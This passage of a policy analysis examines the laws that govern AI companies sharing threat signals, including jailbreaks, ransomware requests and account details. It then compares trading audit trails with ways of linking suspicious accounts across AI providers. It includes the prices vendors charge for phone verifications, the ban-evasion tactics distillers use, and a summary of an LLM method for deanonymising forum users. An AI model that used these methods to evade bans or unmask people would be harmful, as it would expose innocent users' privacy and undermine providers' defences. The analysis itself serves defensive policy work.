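Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But in her September article, she wrote that they had "sought" to add it. The exemption has not become law, and Congress was still negotiating its year-end legislation on 7 December.

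### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters of the Senate bill argue that companies hesitate to warn one another because they fear antitrust suits. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, collects endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says that if companies can share without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". American Compass, a conservative think tank, accepts that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but considers the bill's limits adequate.

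The sponsors say that AI developers have no legal framework comparable to the one for cyber threats. However, they cite no warning that antitrust law prevented, and six companies have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum since March 2025, so the law has evidently not stopped all sharing. It may still have discouraged companies from sharing more sensitive information, since Meserole, the Forum's director, asked Congress for clearer guidance, and the Forum's published examples are more about weaknesses than about people.

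FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the most prominent critic of antitrust exemptions for AI companies, said on 15 September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). New rules could keep smaller competitors out, while an exemption would let the established companies cooperate. Ferguson gave this as his personal opinion and did not name a company or a bill. A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for permission to coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

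The Trump administration has described the companies' request for an exemption as digging a moat around their business, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

These objections are much stronger against a joint slowdown than against threat sharing. If the leading developers agree to delay their models, customers wait longer and the companies face less pressure to improve, but customers lose nothing when developers tell one another about a jailbreak. The Senate bill would be easier to defend if Congress considered the two clauses separately.

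#### Whether guidance would be enough

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about AI companies coordinating a slower rollout. Virtually none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common response was that guidance from the agencies would be useful. The Chamber did not ask about threat sharing, but experts who thought existing law could handle a slowdown would presumably be less worried about companies sharing warnings about threats.

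One contributor pointed out that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that agencies would start weighing lost competition against safety benefits, which they have neither the authority nor the expertise to do. The second contributor cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Threat sharing, however, can usually improve safety without suppressing competition.

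Contributors also argued that agencies can update guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. But agencies can withdraw guidance that companies have come to rely on. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks that AI companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

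A business review letter to the Frontier Model Forum would probably remove most of the antitrust uncertainty about sharing ordinary threat signals. The letter could state which customer details members may share and confirm that each member must decide on any ban itself. A statute would add protection against private lawsuits, but under the Senate bill companies would still have to prove their good faith in court.

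### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets US companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government, despite other laws that might forbid it. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* also lists limits on public-records requests and on regulators' use of the information.

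Before sharing, a company must check for personal information that is not directly related to the threat and remove any it knows about. An engineer reporting an attack can include the network address the attacker used, but not an unrelated customer's messages from the same log.

#### Whether AI signals count as threat indicators

A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control or another attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm an information system or the information on it. Stealing passwords clearly fits this definition, but asking a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus probably does not, because the likely victims are people and the computers keep working normally.

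This distinction makes jailbreaks hard to classify. The Act's definition of a security control covers only measures that protect information systems and their data. A prompt that gets a model to reveal another customer's data defeats such a control, while one that obtains instructions for a biological weapon defeats a safeguard meant to protect the public.

A prompt counts as a cyber threat indicator only if it is necessary to describe a cyber threat. A request for code to break into a named company's network may qualify, but the rest of the conversation may not.

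Account details can qualify as attributes of a threat. For example, an email address that criminals use to open accounts for writing malware helps another provider identify them. But the category of other attributes excludes any that another law prohibits disclosing, so it does not help where a provider most needs permission to share.

There are good arguments on both sides about whether the Act covers distillation. A developer can say that distillers use fraudulent accounts to extract confidential capabilities, which harms the confidentiality of its information. Distillers could reply that they received the model's answers as any customer would. The Act also excludes actions that "solely" violate consumer terms of service. Fraudulent identities and efforts to evade bans would help a developer show that the conduct went further. The exclusion may also not apply to business contracts for API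 access.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add distillation explicitly. That seems right, because a company deciding whether to send a customer's details needs more legal certainty than an arguable interpretation provides.

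#### Two lapses and another deadline

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it six weeks later. According to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), it lapsed again at the end of January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) explains that President Trump signed a spending bill a few days later, on 3 February, that renewed the Act until 30 September 2026.

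A temporary funding law most recently moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Senate passed the funding law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to *Republicans Preemptively Avoid Midterm Government Shutdown* (McKinnon, 2026). These votes were on government funding as a whole, so they are only weak evidence of support for the Act.

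A longer renewal has wide backing, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, will not support it without an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House version of the defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

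On 7 December, four days before the deadline, Congress had not agreed on a new funding law. Senate leaders were preparing a large package that might include the defence bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Either could include another short extension.

If the Act lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force. New sharing will not automatically become illegal, but companies will have to justify it under other laws. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the temporary renewals, although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. AI developers are more likely to be discouraged than established security companies, because many are still deciding what to share.

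### US communications law

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on electronic messages and files, is the main federal limit on disclosing customers' communications. A provider that the law covers generally may not disclose the content of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies. It may give customer records, such as a name, address or payment details, to another private company, but it may give them to a government only with legal process or under an exception.

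An AI provider could legally send a rival a list of suspicious email addresses but still need permission to send one sentence from a prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt would not remove the need for permission, because the law defines content to include information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". Even a note that a user "asked for ransomware" may count as content.

It is unclear whether the law covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store and process data for customers. A provider could argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt, as a shop is when a customer writes to it, and can therefore consent to disclosure. A user could reply that the provider only processes text on the user's behalf. The answer may also differ for an app in which several people and a model exchange messages.

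If the law does apply, a few exceptions may allow a provider to disclose content. Users can consent, and some companies might seek consent in their terms of use, though a court could find a vague clause insufficient. A provider may also disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property. This exception could justify asking a rival for help with a current attack on the provider's own model, but it is a weaker basis for a warning that protects only the rival.

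If a provider's privacy policy promises users that it will not give their conversations to competitors, the FTC could also treat a secret exchange as deceptive.

### EU data-protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers prompts and account records that relate to an identifiable person. A provider needs one of the law's listed grounds to share them. Consent is impractical because a suspect can refuse or withdraw it. The most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to identify a genuine interest, show that sharing is necessary for it and check that the person's rights do not outweigh it.

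The regulation's introductory text recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. A provider would have a good case for sharing an email address that someone had used to open hundreds of fraudulent accounts, but a poor case for sharing a year of that person's conversations, since a rival could identify the person with much less information.

A company needs more than a legitimate interest to share prompts that reveal a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, because the GDPR gives this information special protection. The GDPR also restricts how private companies handle data about criminal offences, and national laws differ on when a company may keep a record of suspected crimes. The label "suspected terrorist" beside an address may therefore create more legal trouble than the address itself.

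The recipient must also normally tell the person within a month that it has obtained their data and where the data came from. It can withhold this notice if giving it would seriously undermine the purpose for which the data are being used, as it might during an investigation, but it could not easily justify withholding it forever.

Providers have less freedom to share business customers' data, because those customers often control it. A provider would generally need a contract that allows sharing, or another legal basis for doing so on its own account.

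### Wrongly blacklisted users

When AI companies share information about users, one company's mistake can shut a person out of most of the leading AI services. Suppose a provider screens a million accounts, 100 of which belong to dangerous users. Its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,090 flagged accounts then belong to innocent people. If the provider shares the list and five rivals automatically ban everyone on it, those people lose access to six services.

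Real screening may be more or less accurate than this, and providers can have staff review alerts before sharing them. Many of the people flagged will still be innocent, because dangerous users are rare. A toxicologist, a security researcher and a novelist writing about a bombing may all send prompts that look alarming out of context. Someone whose card details were stolen may appear on the list without ever having used AI.

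US law gives such people limited help. Someone whom a provider falsely calls a criminal could sue for defamation, but many states protect good-faith statements between parties with a shared interest. The 2015 Act may block other claims if the provider followed its rules. Most users would also struggle to find out that a rival provider's warning had caused their ban.

EU law gives people more ways to object. They can ask a company for their data, request corrections and object to processing that the company justifies by its legitimate interests. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A shared risk rating could raise a similar issue if the companies receiving it ban people without human review and losing access seriously affects those people. A developer whose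 business depends on an API would have a better claim than someone who can easily switch chatbots.

The simplest safeguard is for a recipient to treat a warning as a reason to examine its own records, not to close an account. Providers could also attach an expiry date to each warning and notify recipients when they reverse a ban. A shared appeals procedure would help people who do not know which company made the original mistake.

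### Government access by the back door

The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may tell the government about its own customers. If Anthropic sends Google the email address of someone who has no Google account, Google could arguably give that address to the government without restriction under the Act, because the person is not its customer. A shared database might also fall outside the law if its operator provides no communications service. Police who would have needed a subpoena to get a record from one company could then ask another for it informally.

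The 2015 Act allows more direct access. Companies may share indicators with federal agencies, which can use them for cybersecurity and for certain investigations, including those into threats of death, serious economic harm, fraud and espionage. The agencies generally cannot use them to regulate the companies' lawful activities. This limit protects a provider that reports its own weakness, but it gives less protection to a customer whose details are in the report.

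The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution may limit information-sharing arrangements between AI companies. It restricts searches by the government and usually does not apply to a private company that examines its own records, but a court may treat the company as acting for the government if officials direct the search. A sharing scheme would be easier to defend if companies chose their own searches and recorded any requests from officials.

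Members could also adopt the Intermarket Surveillance Group's rule that a recipient needs the supplier's permission before passing information to a government. A contract cannot override a court order, but it could stop members from handing over information informally. Senator Paul's objection to the 2015 Act concerns a related danger, that officials will use friendly contacts with companies to get them to do things the law does not let officials order.

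### An email address, a payment hash and three prompts

Suppose a US provider suspects that a customer in Spain is preparing to attack a hospital with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The provider wants to send a rival the customer's email address, a hash of the payment card and three prompts. A hash is a string of characters that a formula computes from other data, so two companies using the same formula can tell whether they have seen the same card. One prompt contains a jailbreak, one asks for code to lock the hospital's files, and one asks about the side effects of an antidepressant.

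Antitrust law is the smallest obstacle, because none of the items discloses prices or product plans and the warning has an obvious security purpose. The rival should keep the address away from its sales staff and decide for itself whether to ban the customer. Liability and privacy law require a closer look at each item.

| Item | 2015 Act | US communications law | EU data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
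| Email address | Probably fits, if it helps identify the attacker | A provider may give it to a private company | Legitimate interests are a plausible ground |
| Payment hash | Probably fits for the same reason | Same as the email address | Probably still personal data, with the same ground |
| Jailbreak | Fits if it defeats a control that protects computers or data | Content, so the provider needs an exception or the 2015 Act | Few concerns if the text identifies nobody |
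| Request for ransomware | Good case, because it describes a planned cyberattack | Content, as above | Plausible ground, but rules on criminal data may apply |
| Medical question | Does not fit, and the provider should remove it | Content, with no obvious exception | Health data, with no good reason to share |

Hashing the card number does not make it anonymous. In a 2025 case, the EU's highest court held that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the rival could match the hash to one of its own customers, which is why the company sends it. If the attacker used a stolen card, the match might lead to the victim.

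The provider could send the jailbreak separately, without the customer's details, so that the rival could repair its model. It has a good reason to link the ransomware request to the email address, because the request gives the rival grounds to investigate. The 2015 Act offers the clearest US permission to do so, but it does not override the GDPR. The provider would also need to record why the Spanish customer's interests did not outweigh the danger to the hospital.

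If the 2015 Act lapses on 11 December, US communications law would still let the provider send the email address and the hash. The provider would be much less certain that it could share the ransomware request, and the Senate's antitrust bill would not help because it leaves privacy law unchanged. If the provider believed that an attack was about to endanger patients, an emergency exception would let it show the request to the police, but not to a rival.

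## Combining trading records: identifiers, formats and clocks

The US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, had a legal right to nearly every record they wanted after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, but they needed almost five months to explain it and published their joint account on 30 September. That afternoon, share indices that were already down about 4 per cent fell a further 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier.

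### Why the reconstruction took so long

No single database held every order for US shares in 2010. FINRA's audit trail covered Nasdaq-listed shares but not shares listed on other exchanges, which FINRA added in 2011. The options exchanges had their own audit trail. The blue sheets that brokers supplied on request listed completed trades but not cancelled orders, and did not yet include the time of a trade.

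According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming", and prone to error. Staff first had to convert the records into one format, then match them using details that both sources contained. If one source identified an order by a number that the other lacked, someone had to match the records by hand.

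The joint account attributed much of the fall to a mutual fund company's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash, his software kept up to $200 million of sell orders in the same futures market and moved them as the price changed so that they were unlikely to be filled. US authorities announced charges against him in April 2015, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the next year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the fall, because he switched the program off shortly before the steepest part.

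CME ran the futures market and had records of all of Sarao's orders, so scattered records do not explain why the charges took so long. CME had already questioned him about large orders he cancelled before the market opened. The CFTC took up the case after a whistleblower studied the order data and pointed out the pattern.

### What firms report to the Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a rule to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012. The CAT still does not include futures, so it would not contain Sarao's orders.

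Exchanges, FINRA and brokers report each order's arrival from the customer, each time a firm sends it on, and any change, cancellation or trade. When an order passes from one firm to another, both report it. FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary, runs the database as a contractor and links the reports.

The trading records have some gaps. Traders who call out orders and quotes on an exchange floor do not have to report the spoken version before August 2030. Brokers sometimes combine several customers' orders into one larger order. A broker whose systems for managing and executing orders are not connected does not have to link the larger order to those customers until 2028.

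### Following one order

Suppose that on a Monday morning a customer of broker A orders 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which divides it between two exchanges. The reports might look like this, with simplified order numbers:

| Time | Reported by | Event | Order numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives an order for 1,000 shares | A1 |
| 10:00:00.040 | Broker A | Sends it to broker B | A1, sent as R7 |
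| 10:00:00.045 | Broker B | Receives it | R7, recorded as B3 |
| 10:00:00.050 | Broker B | Sends 600 to exchange X and 400 to exchange Y | B3, sent as R8 and R9 |
| 10:00:00.051 | Exchange X | Receives 600 and completes the trade | R8 |
| 10:00:00.052 | Exchange Y | Receives 400 | R9 |
| 10:00:04.000 | Exchange Y | Cancels the 400 | R9 |

No firm reports the order's full history. Exchange X does not know that the customer wanted 1,000 shares, and broker A may not know which exchanges broker B chose. FINRA CAT follows the shared numbers from A1 to R7, B3, R8 and R9, then gives the whole chain one identifier. The exchanges' plan for the CAT calls this a "daisy chain approach".

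The firms must submit their reports by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, Eastern time. FINRA CAT checks them and tells the firms about initial errors by noon. If broker B had reported R1 instead of R7, the two brokers' reports would not link. Broker A's order would seem to vanish after leaving the firm, and broker B's order would appear to have no customer. Broker B would have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to correct the number.

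Regulators can see the raw reports by 8 a.m. Wednesday, but the corrected and linked version may not be ready until 8 a.m. the following Tuesday. The CAT is therefore a tool for investigating past trading. Exchanges still rely on their own data for live monitoring, as SEC staff noted in 2020.

### Recognising a customer without storing a tax number

The chain leads back to an account at broker A, which the broker identifies with its own code. If the same customer also has an account at broker C, that broker will use an unrelated code. To link the accounts, investigators need something both brokers know about the customer, which in the United States is usually a Social Security number or another taxpayer number.

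The original plan was to collect customers' tax numbers. Each broker now runs the number through the same formula and sends only the coded result to an isolated part of the CAT, which transforms it again to produce a customer ID. If two brokers start with the same tax number, their accounts receive the same ID, but neither broker learns the ID.

Coding the number once would give weak protection, because a Social Security number has only nine digits and anyone who knew the formula could run all billion possibilities through it and look for a match. Transforming the result again, and keeping the first coded value apart from the trading data, makes this much harder for someone who steals the trading records. The Financial Information Forum, a group that includes brokers and technology vendors, has still raised concerns about the CAT keeping some of the information used to make the IDs.

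The customer ID lets a regulator find a person's trades across brokers and exchanges. The manipulator in the earlier example, who bought call options and then drove up the share price, could no longer hide the connection just by using different brokers for the options and the shares. But the ID does not connect a trader to a cousin or a shell company, because they have different tax numbers. Foreign customers can also have several IDs if they show different government documents to different brokers.

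To learn the person's name, the regulator has to ask the brokers, using their account codes. Blue sheets do not include these codes, so for now the regulator has to make the request manually. In March 2026 the exchanges told the SEC that FINRA was considering how to build a system for sending such requests electronically.

In 2025 the exchanges asked for comments on saving money by dropping customer IDs. Industry groups warned that regulators would then have to send brokers more requests for records. The New York Stock Exchange had already told the SEC that its exchanges needed the IDs to do their regulatory work effectively.

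### How accurate the clocks must be

Brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and clocks used only for manual orders within one second. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would set the same limits. It would also require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and to keep the results for three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The existing limit for exchanges' electronic systems is 100 microseconds, or a tenth of a millisecond.

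Two brokers' clocks can each be within a 50-millisecond limit and still differ from each other by up to 100 milliseconds. In the table, broker B received the order 5 milliseconds after broker A sent it. If their clocks had been slightly different, the order could have appeared to arrive before it was sent. The shared order number resolves this by showing that both records describe the same order, which must have been sent before it was received.

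Unconnected orders are harder to put in sequence. Suppose a trader buys shares through broker C and cancels a large deceptive sell order at broker A 30 milliseconds later. The brokers' clocks cannot show which came first, but the exchanges' clocks can, since they should differ by no more than 200 microseconds.

### Delays, volume and cost

The CAT took 12 years to complete after the SEC adopted its rule. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges hired Thesys Technologies to build the database but replaced it with FINRA in 2019 after it missed deadlines. Brokers began reporting in 2020. FINRA retired its older audit trail in September 2021, after finding the new data accurate and reliable enough. The exchanges declared the CAT fully implemented in July 2024.

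By then it was far larger and more expensive than the SEC had expected:

| | Forecast in 2016 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025 |

A million records cost about $1.60 by these figures, compared with a forecast of $3.80. The forecast was wrong mainly about volume, much of which came from options. Options markets produced about 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and nearly 244 billion by March 2025.

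The exchanges have since cut the 2026 budget to $156 million, partly by processing and storing less. They may now delete market makers' options quotes after six months and all other data after three years. Short storage periods can hinder slow investigations. Almost five years passed between the flash crash and the charges against Sarao, so under this rule the exchanges could have deleted that day's orders before he was charged, unless investigators had saved a copy.

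The 2016 plan initially set a maximum error rate of 5 per cent. At 2024 volumes, that would allow about 30 billion faulty records every trading day. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether to require a particular error rate and how to calculate it. Even a low average error rate would not make every investigation reliable, because one wrong order number can break the link between a customer and a trade.

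Critics also blame the way the exchanges govern the system. Each exchange has a vote, and so does FINRA, but brokers have none even though they help pay for the CAT. FINRA has complained that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everyone else. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, makes a similar complaint about "insular decision making" in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The complaint about voting is fair, even though brokers have an obvious interest in paying less, because a group that owns several exchanges can outvote FINRA regardless of the group's share of trading or costs.

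### The dispute over personal details

The first plan for the CAT would have put tax numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth in one place for anyone who traded US shares. The SEC has removed these details in stages:

- In March 2020, it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' tax numbers, dates of birth and account numbers.
- In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of people in the United States.
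- In January 2026, it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the details they already held.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, led the opposition to the CAT. Its president called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to hackers and warrantless government surveillance (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Other opponents sued in Texas to challenge the SEC's authority to create it. When an internal watchdog investigated leaked SEC case files in July 2026, the association cited the leak as proof that the danger continued (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*).

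A database without names is less useful to a thief, but regulators still need names for investigations and now get them from brokers, often through blue sheets. The Financial Information Forum told the SEC that one reply could contain "tens or hundreds of thousands" of unencrypted Social Security numbers, linked to particular trades. Removing personal details from the CAT has therefore moved some of the risk to an older system that may be less secure. A protected system for requesting these details could reduce that risk without putting everyone's details back in the central database.

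The civil-liberties objection remains even without names, because the CAT still records the trades of millions of people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing, and a regulator can identify any of them by asking a broker. In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked how to stop staff from using the system to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Existing rules limit access to regulatory work, ban commercial use of the combined data and require the system to log what users do.

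### The court ruling and the SEC's plan to take over

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the CAT's funding method in a case brought by Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association. The judges found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their entire share of the cost to brokers, and that it had relied on an outdated economic analysis. They put the ruling on hold to give the SEC time for a new analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The court did not rule that the database itself was illegal.

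The SEC approved a new method in March 2026. The exchanges and FINRA pay a third of each trade's share of the system's cost, and the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. The exchanges may not add a special fee to recover their third from brokers, and they must stop billing brokers after March 2028. Opponents challenged this method in the same court within days.

By August, SEC chairman Paul Atkins was planning to rescind the 2012 rule altogether (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The SEC published its proposal on 20 November. Exchanges and brokers would continue to report much the same data, but directly to the SEC, which would own the system and pay for it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

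The proposal would make one agency answerable for the cost. It would do less to address concerns about government surveillance, since the government would control the records directly. The exchanges also need to know whether they would keep their access to the records. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access for all self-regulatory organisations, according to Legis1.

### The European system

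Since January 2018, investment firms in the European Union have reported completed transactions to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The EU has no single database of orders. Each transaction report uses a common file format with 65 fields, including the buyer, the seller and the person or algorithm that made the decision. National regulators pass reports to one another through a system run by the European Securities and Markets Authority, so the French regulator can see a German firm's trades in a French share without asking for them.

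Companies need a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code listed in a public register. Regulators promoted the code after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to identify which firms had dealings with which parts of Lehman Brothers. The register can also show a company's parent, which could help to link affiliates like Jane Street's, which SEBI first connected through an email domain. This would be less useful against a shell company that conceals its owner.

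The rules specify which identifier firms must use for individuals of each nationality, so two firms should report the same customer in the same way. The identifier may be a national identity number, a passport number or a code made from the person's name and date of birth. European reports also include names and birth dates, which US regulators have removed from the CAT.

Transaction reports leave out orders that never trade, so they are of limited use against spoofing. Trading venues must keep order records for five years and supply them when their national regulator asks. Investigators following deceptive orders across several countries have therefore had to request the records, as members of the Intermarket Surveillance Group do. A 2024 amendment to EU market-abuse law requires regulators of venues with significant cross-border trading to set up a mechanism for exchanging order data continuously.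 The records stay with the national authorities, which avoids creating one large target for hackers but requires the authorities to keep their systems compatible.

The EU's clock rules are stricter for brokers than the US rules, which allow an error of 50 milliseconds. The EU rules that took effect in 2018 allow high-frequency traders 100 microseconds, 1/500 of the US limit, and most other electronic traders one millisecond.

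### What identifiers, clocks and formats each do

Suppose a spoofer uses a different broker on each of two exchanges. A common format lets an investigator put both exchanges' events in one list. Accurate clocks put the events in order and show that the cancellation followed the purchase. The identifier shows that the same person was behind both accounts.

| Standard | Job | United States | European Union |
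|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Joins accounts | Customer ID made from a coded tax number | Company code, or an official number or name-based code for individuals |
| Clock | Orders events | 50 milliseconds for most brokers' clocks, 100 microseconds for exchanges | 100 microseconds for the fastest traders, one millisecond for most others |
| Format | Makes records comparable | Common definitions, but several file formats | One file format with fixed fields |

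A poor data format mostly wastes time and money. FINRA CAT accepts several file formats and has to convert them, which SEC staff say makes the data harder to process and interpret. Even a perfect format would not correct a false entry, such as a customer's account labelled as the firm's own.

Investigators can sometimes correct for a bad clock if they know how far it drifted. A missing identifier is harder to replace, because two accounts that one person opened under different identities can seem to belong to different people, even if the formats and clocks match. AI providers could agree on formats and clocks fairly easily, but most do not collect a tax number or any other identifier that is the same at every company.

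## Matching suspicious accounts across AI providers

Without a shared identifier like the one US regulators make from tax numbers, AI providers would have to match accounts by details that a customer can change, such as an email address, or by similarities in how the accounts behave. These matches may be wrong, and finding them requires searching data about many people who have done nothing suspicious.

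### Signals that can link accounts

The ratings below are rough. An organised group with money can change almost any of these details, while most ordinary users never try.

| Signal | How well it links accounts | How easily an actor can change it | What it reveals about innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Very well if reused, otherwise not at all | Almost free | Identity, and a way to find their other accounts |
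| Phone number | Well for ordinary users, poorly for rented numbers | Cents to a few dollars | Identity and country |
| Payment details | Well if the same card pays for several accounts | Cheap with virtual or stolen cards | Finances, or the identity of a theft victim |
| Network address | Poorly alone, since offices and households share one | Cheap | Approximate location, sometimes employer |
| Device | Fairly well | Takes some effort | Which accounts share a computer or phone |
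| Prompt text | Well for copied templates, unevenly for personal style | Takes continuing effort | Health, work, opinions and private plans |
| Behaviour over time | Well for groups of accounts run by software | Takes effort and can slow the work | Working hours and habits |

Many services send a code to a phone number before they open an account, on the theory that numbers are harder to get than email addresses. But vendors sell cheap verifications for more than 500 online platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. At the US average, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,240, though some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to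 verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked only 21 per cent of the time.

Vendors also use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so if the same phone number appears at two AI providers, the accounts may belong to two strangers who bought from the same vendor. The match is good evidence that something is wrong with both accounts but weak evidence that one person controls them.

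Nearly 5,000 of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a user who keeps switching accounts must still get new payment and verification details each time, and the switching may itself look unusual.

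A correct link between accounts can also lead to the wrong person. Anthropic found that one account used the same proxies as a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The network evidence identified the reseller but provided no information about that customer.

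#### Linking people by what they write

Language models have made it much easier to recognise a person from ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system that extracts personal details and habits from someone's posts, searches for similar profiles and then compares the best candidates closely. They used it to match users of Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles after removing names and links. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, the system identified 45.1 per cent of the users, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older method.

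On a harder test, which matched people across Reddit's film forums, the system found only 2.8 per cent of the matches at the same accuracy. Every person in these tests had a match, which makes the task easier than searching a rival's customers for someone who may not be among them.

The researchers also tested whether an AI agent could identify scientists from interviews about how they used AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some identifying details removed. By the researchers' judgement, the agent correctly named 9 of the 33 scientists and wrongly named 2. Removing names from prompts before sharing them would therefore not protect everyone. The technique would probably work worst on the accounts providers most want to link, because distillers use software to write their prompts, which contain little personal information. A reused prompt template is better evidence than writing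 style that such accounts are linked.

### Formats for threat and incident records

Security companies already exchange threat records in a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A STIX indicator contains a pattern to look for, such as an email or network address, and the date from which it applies. It can also include an end date and a confidence score. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for sending these records. One company puts them on a server, and other companies' software collects them automatically.

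STIX can record much of what AI companies find. After the dating fraud, Anthropic published the operator's web domains, a network address, a server name and the names of two mobile apps, all of which fit in a STIX record. The company privately sent Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded store reviews.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, built its AI incident-sharing scheme on STIX. The records cover the affected AI system and its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected, according to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). Anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data, according to MITRE's announcement of the scheme. The form has few required fields, which makes reporting easier (IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024)). Other companies can learn how an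 attack works from the anonymised records, but a provider cannot use them to identify which of its customers to investigate.

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria help governments compare incidents and the resulting harm. Like MITRE's scheme, the framework is poorly suited to linking accounts.

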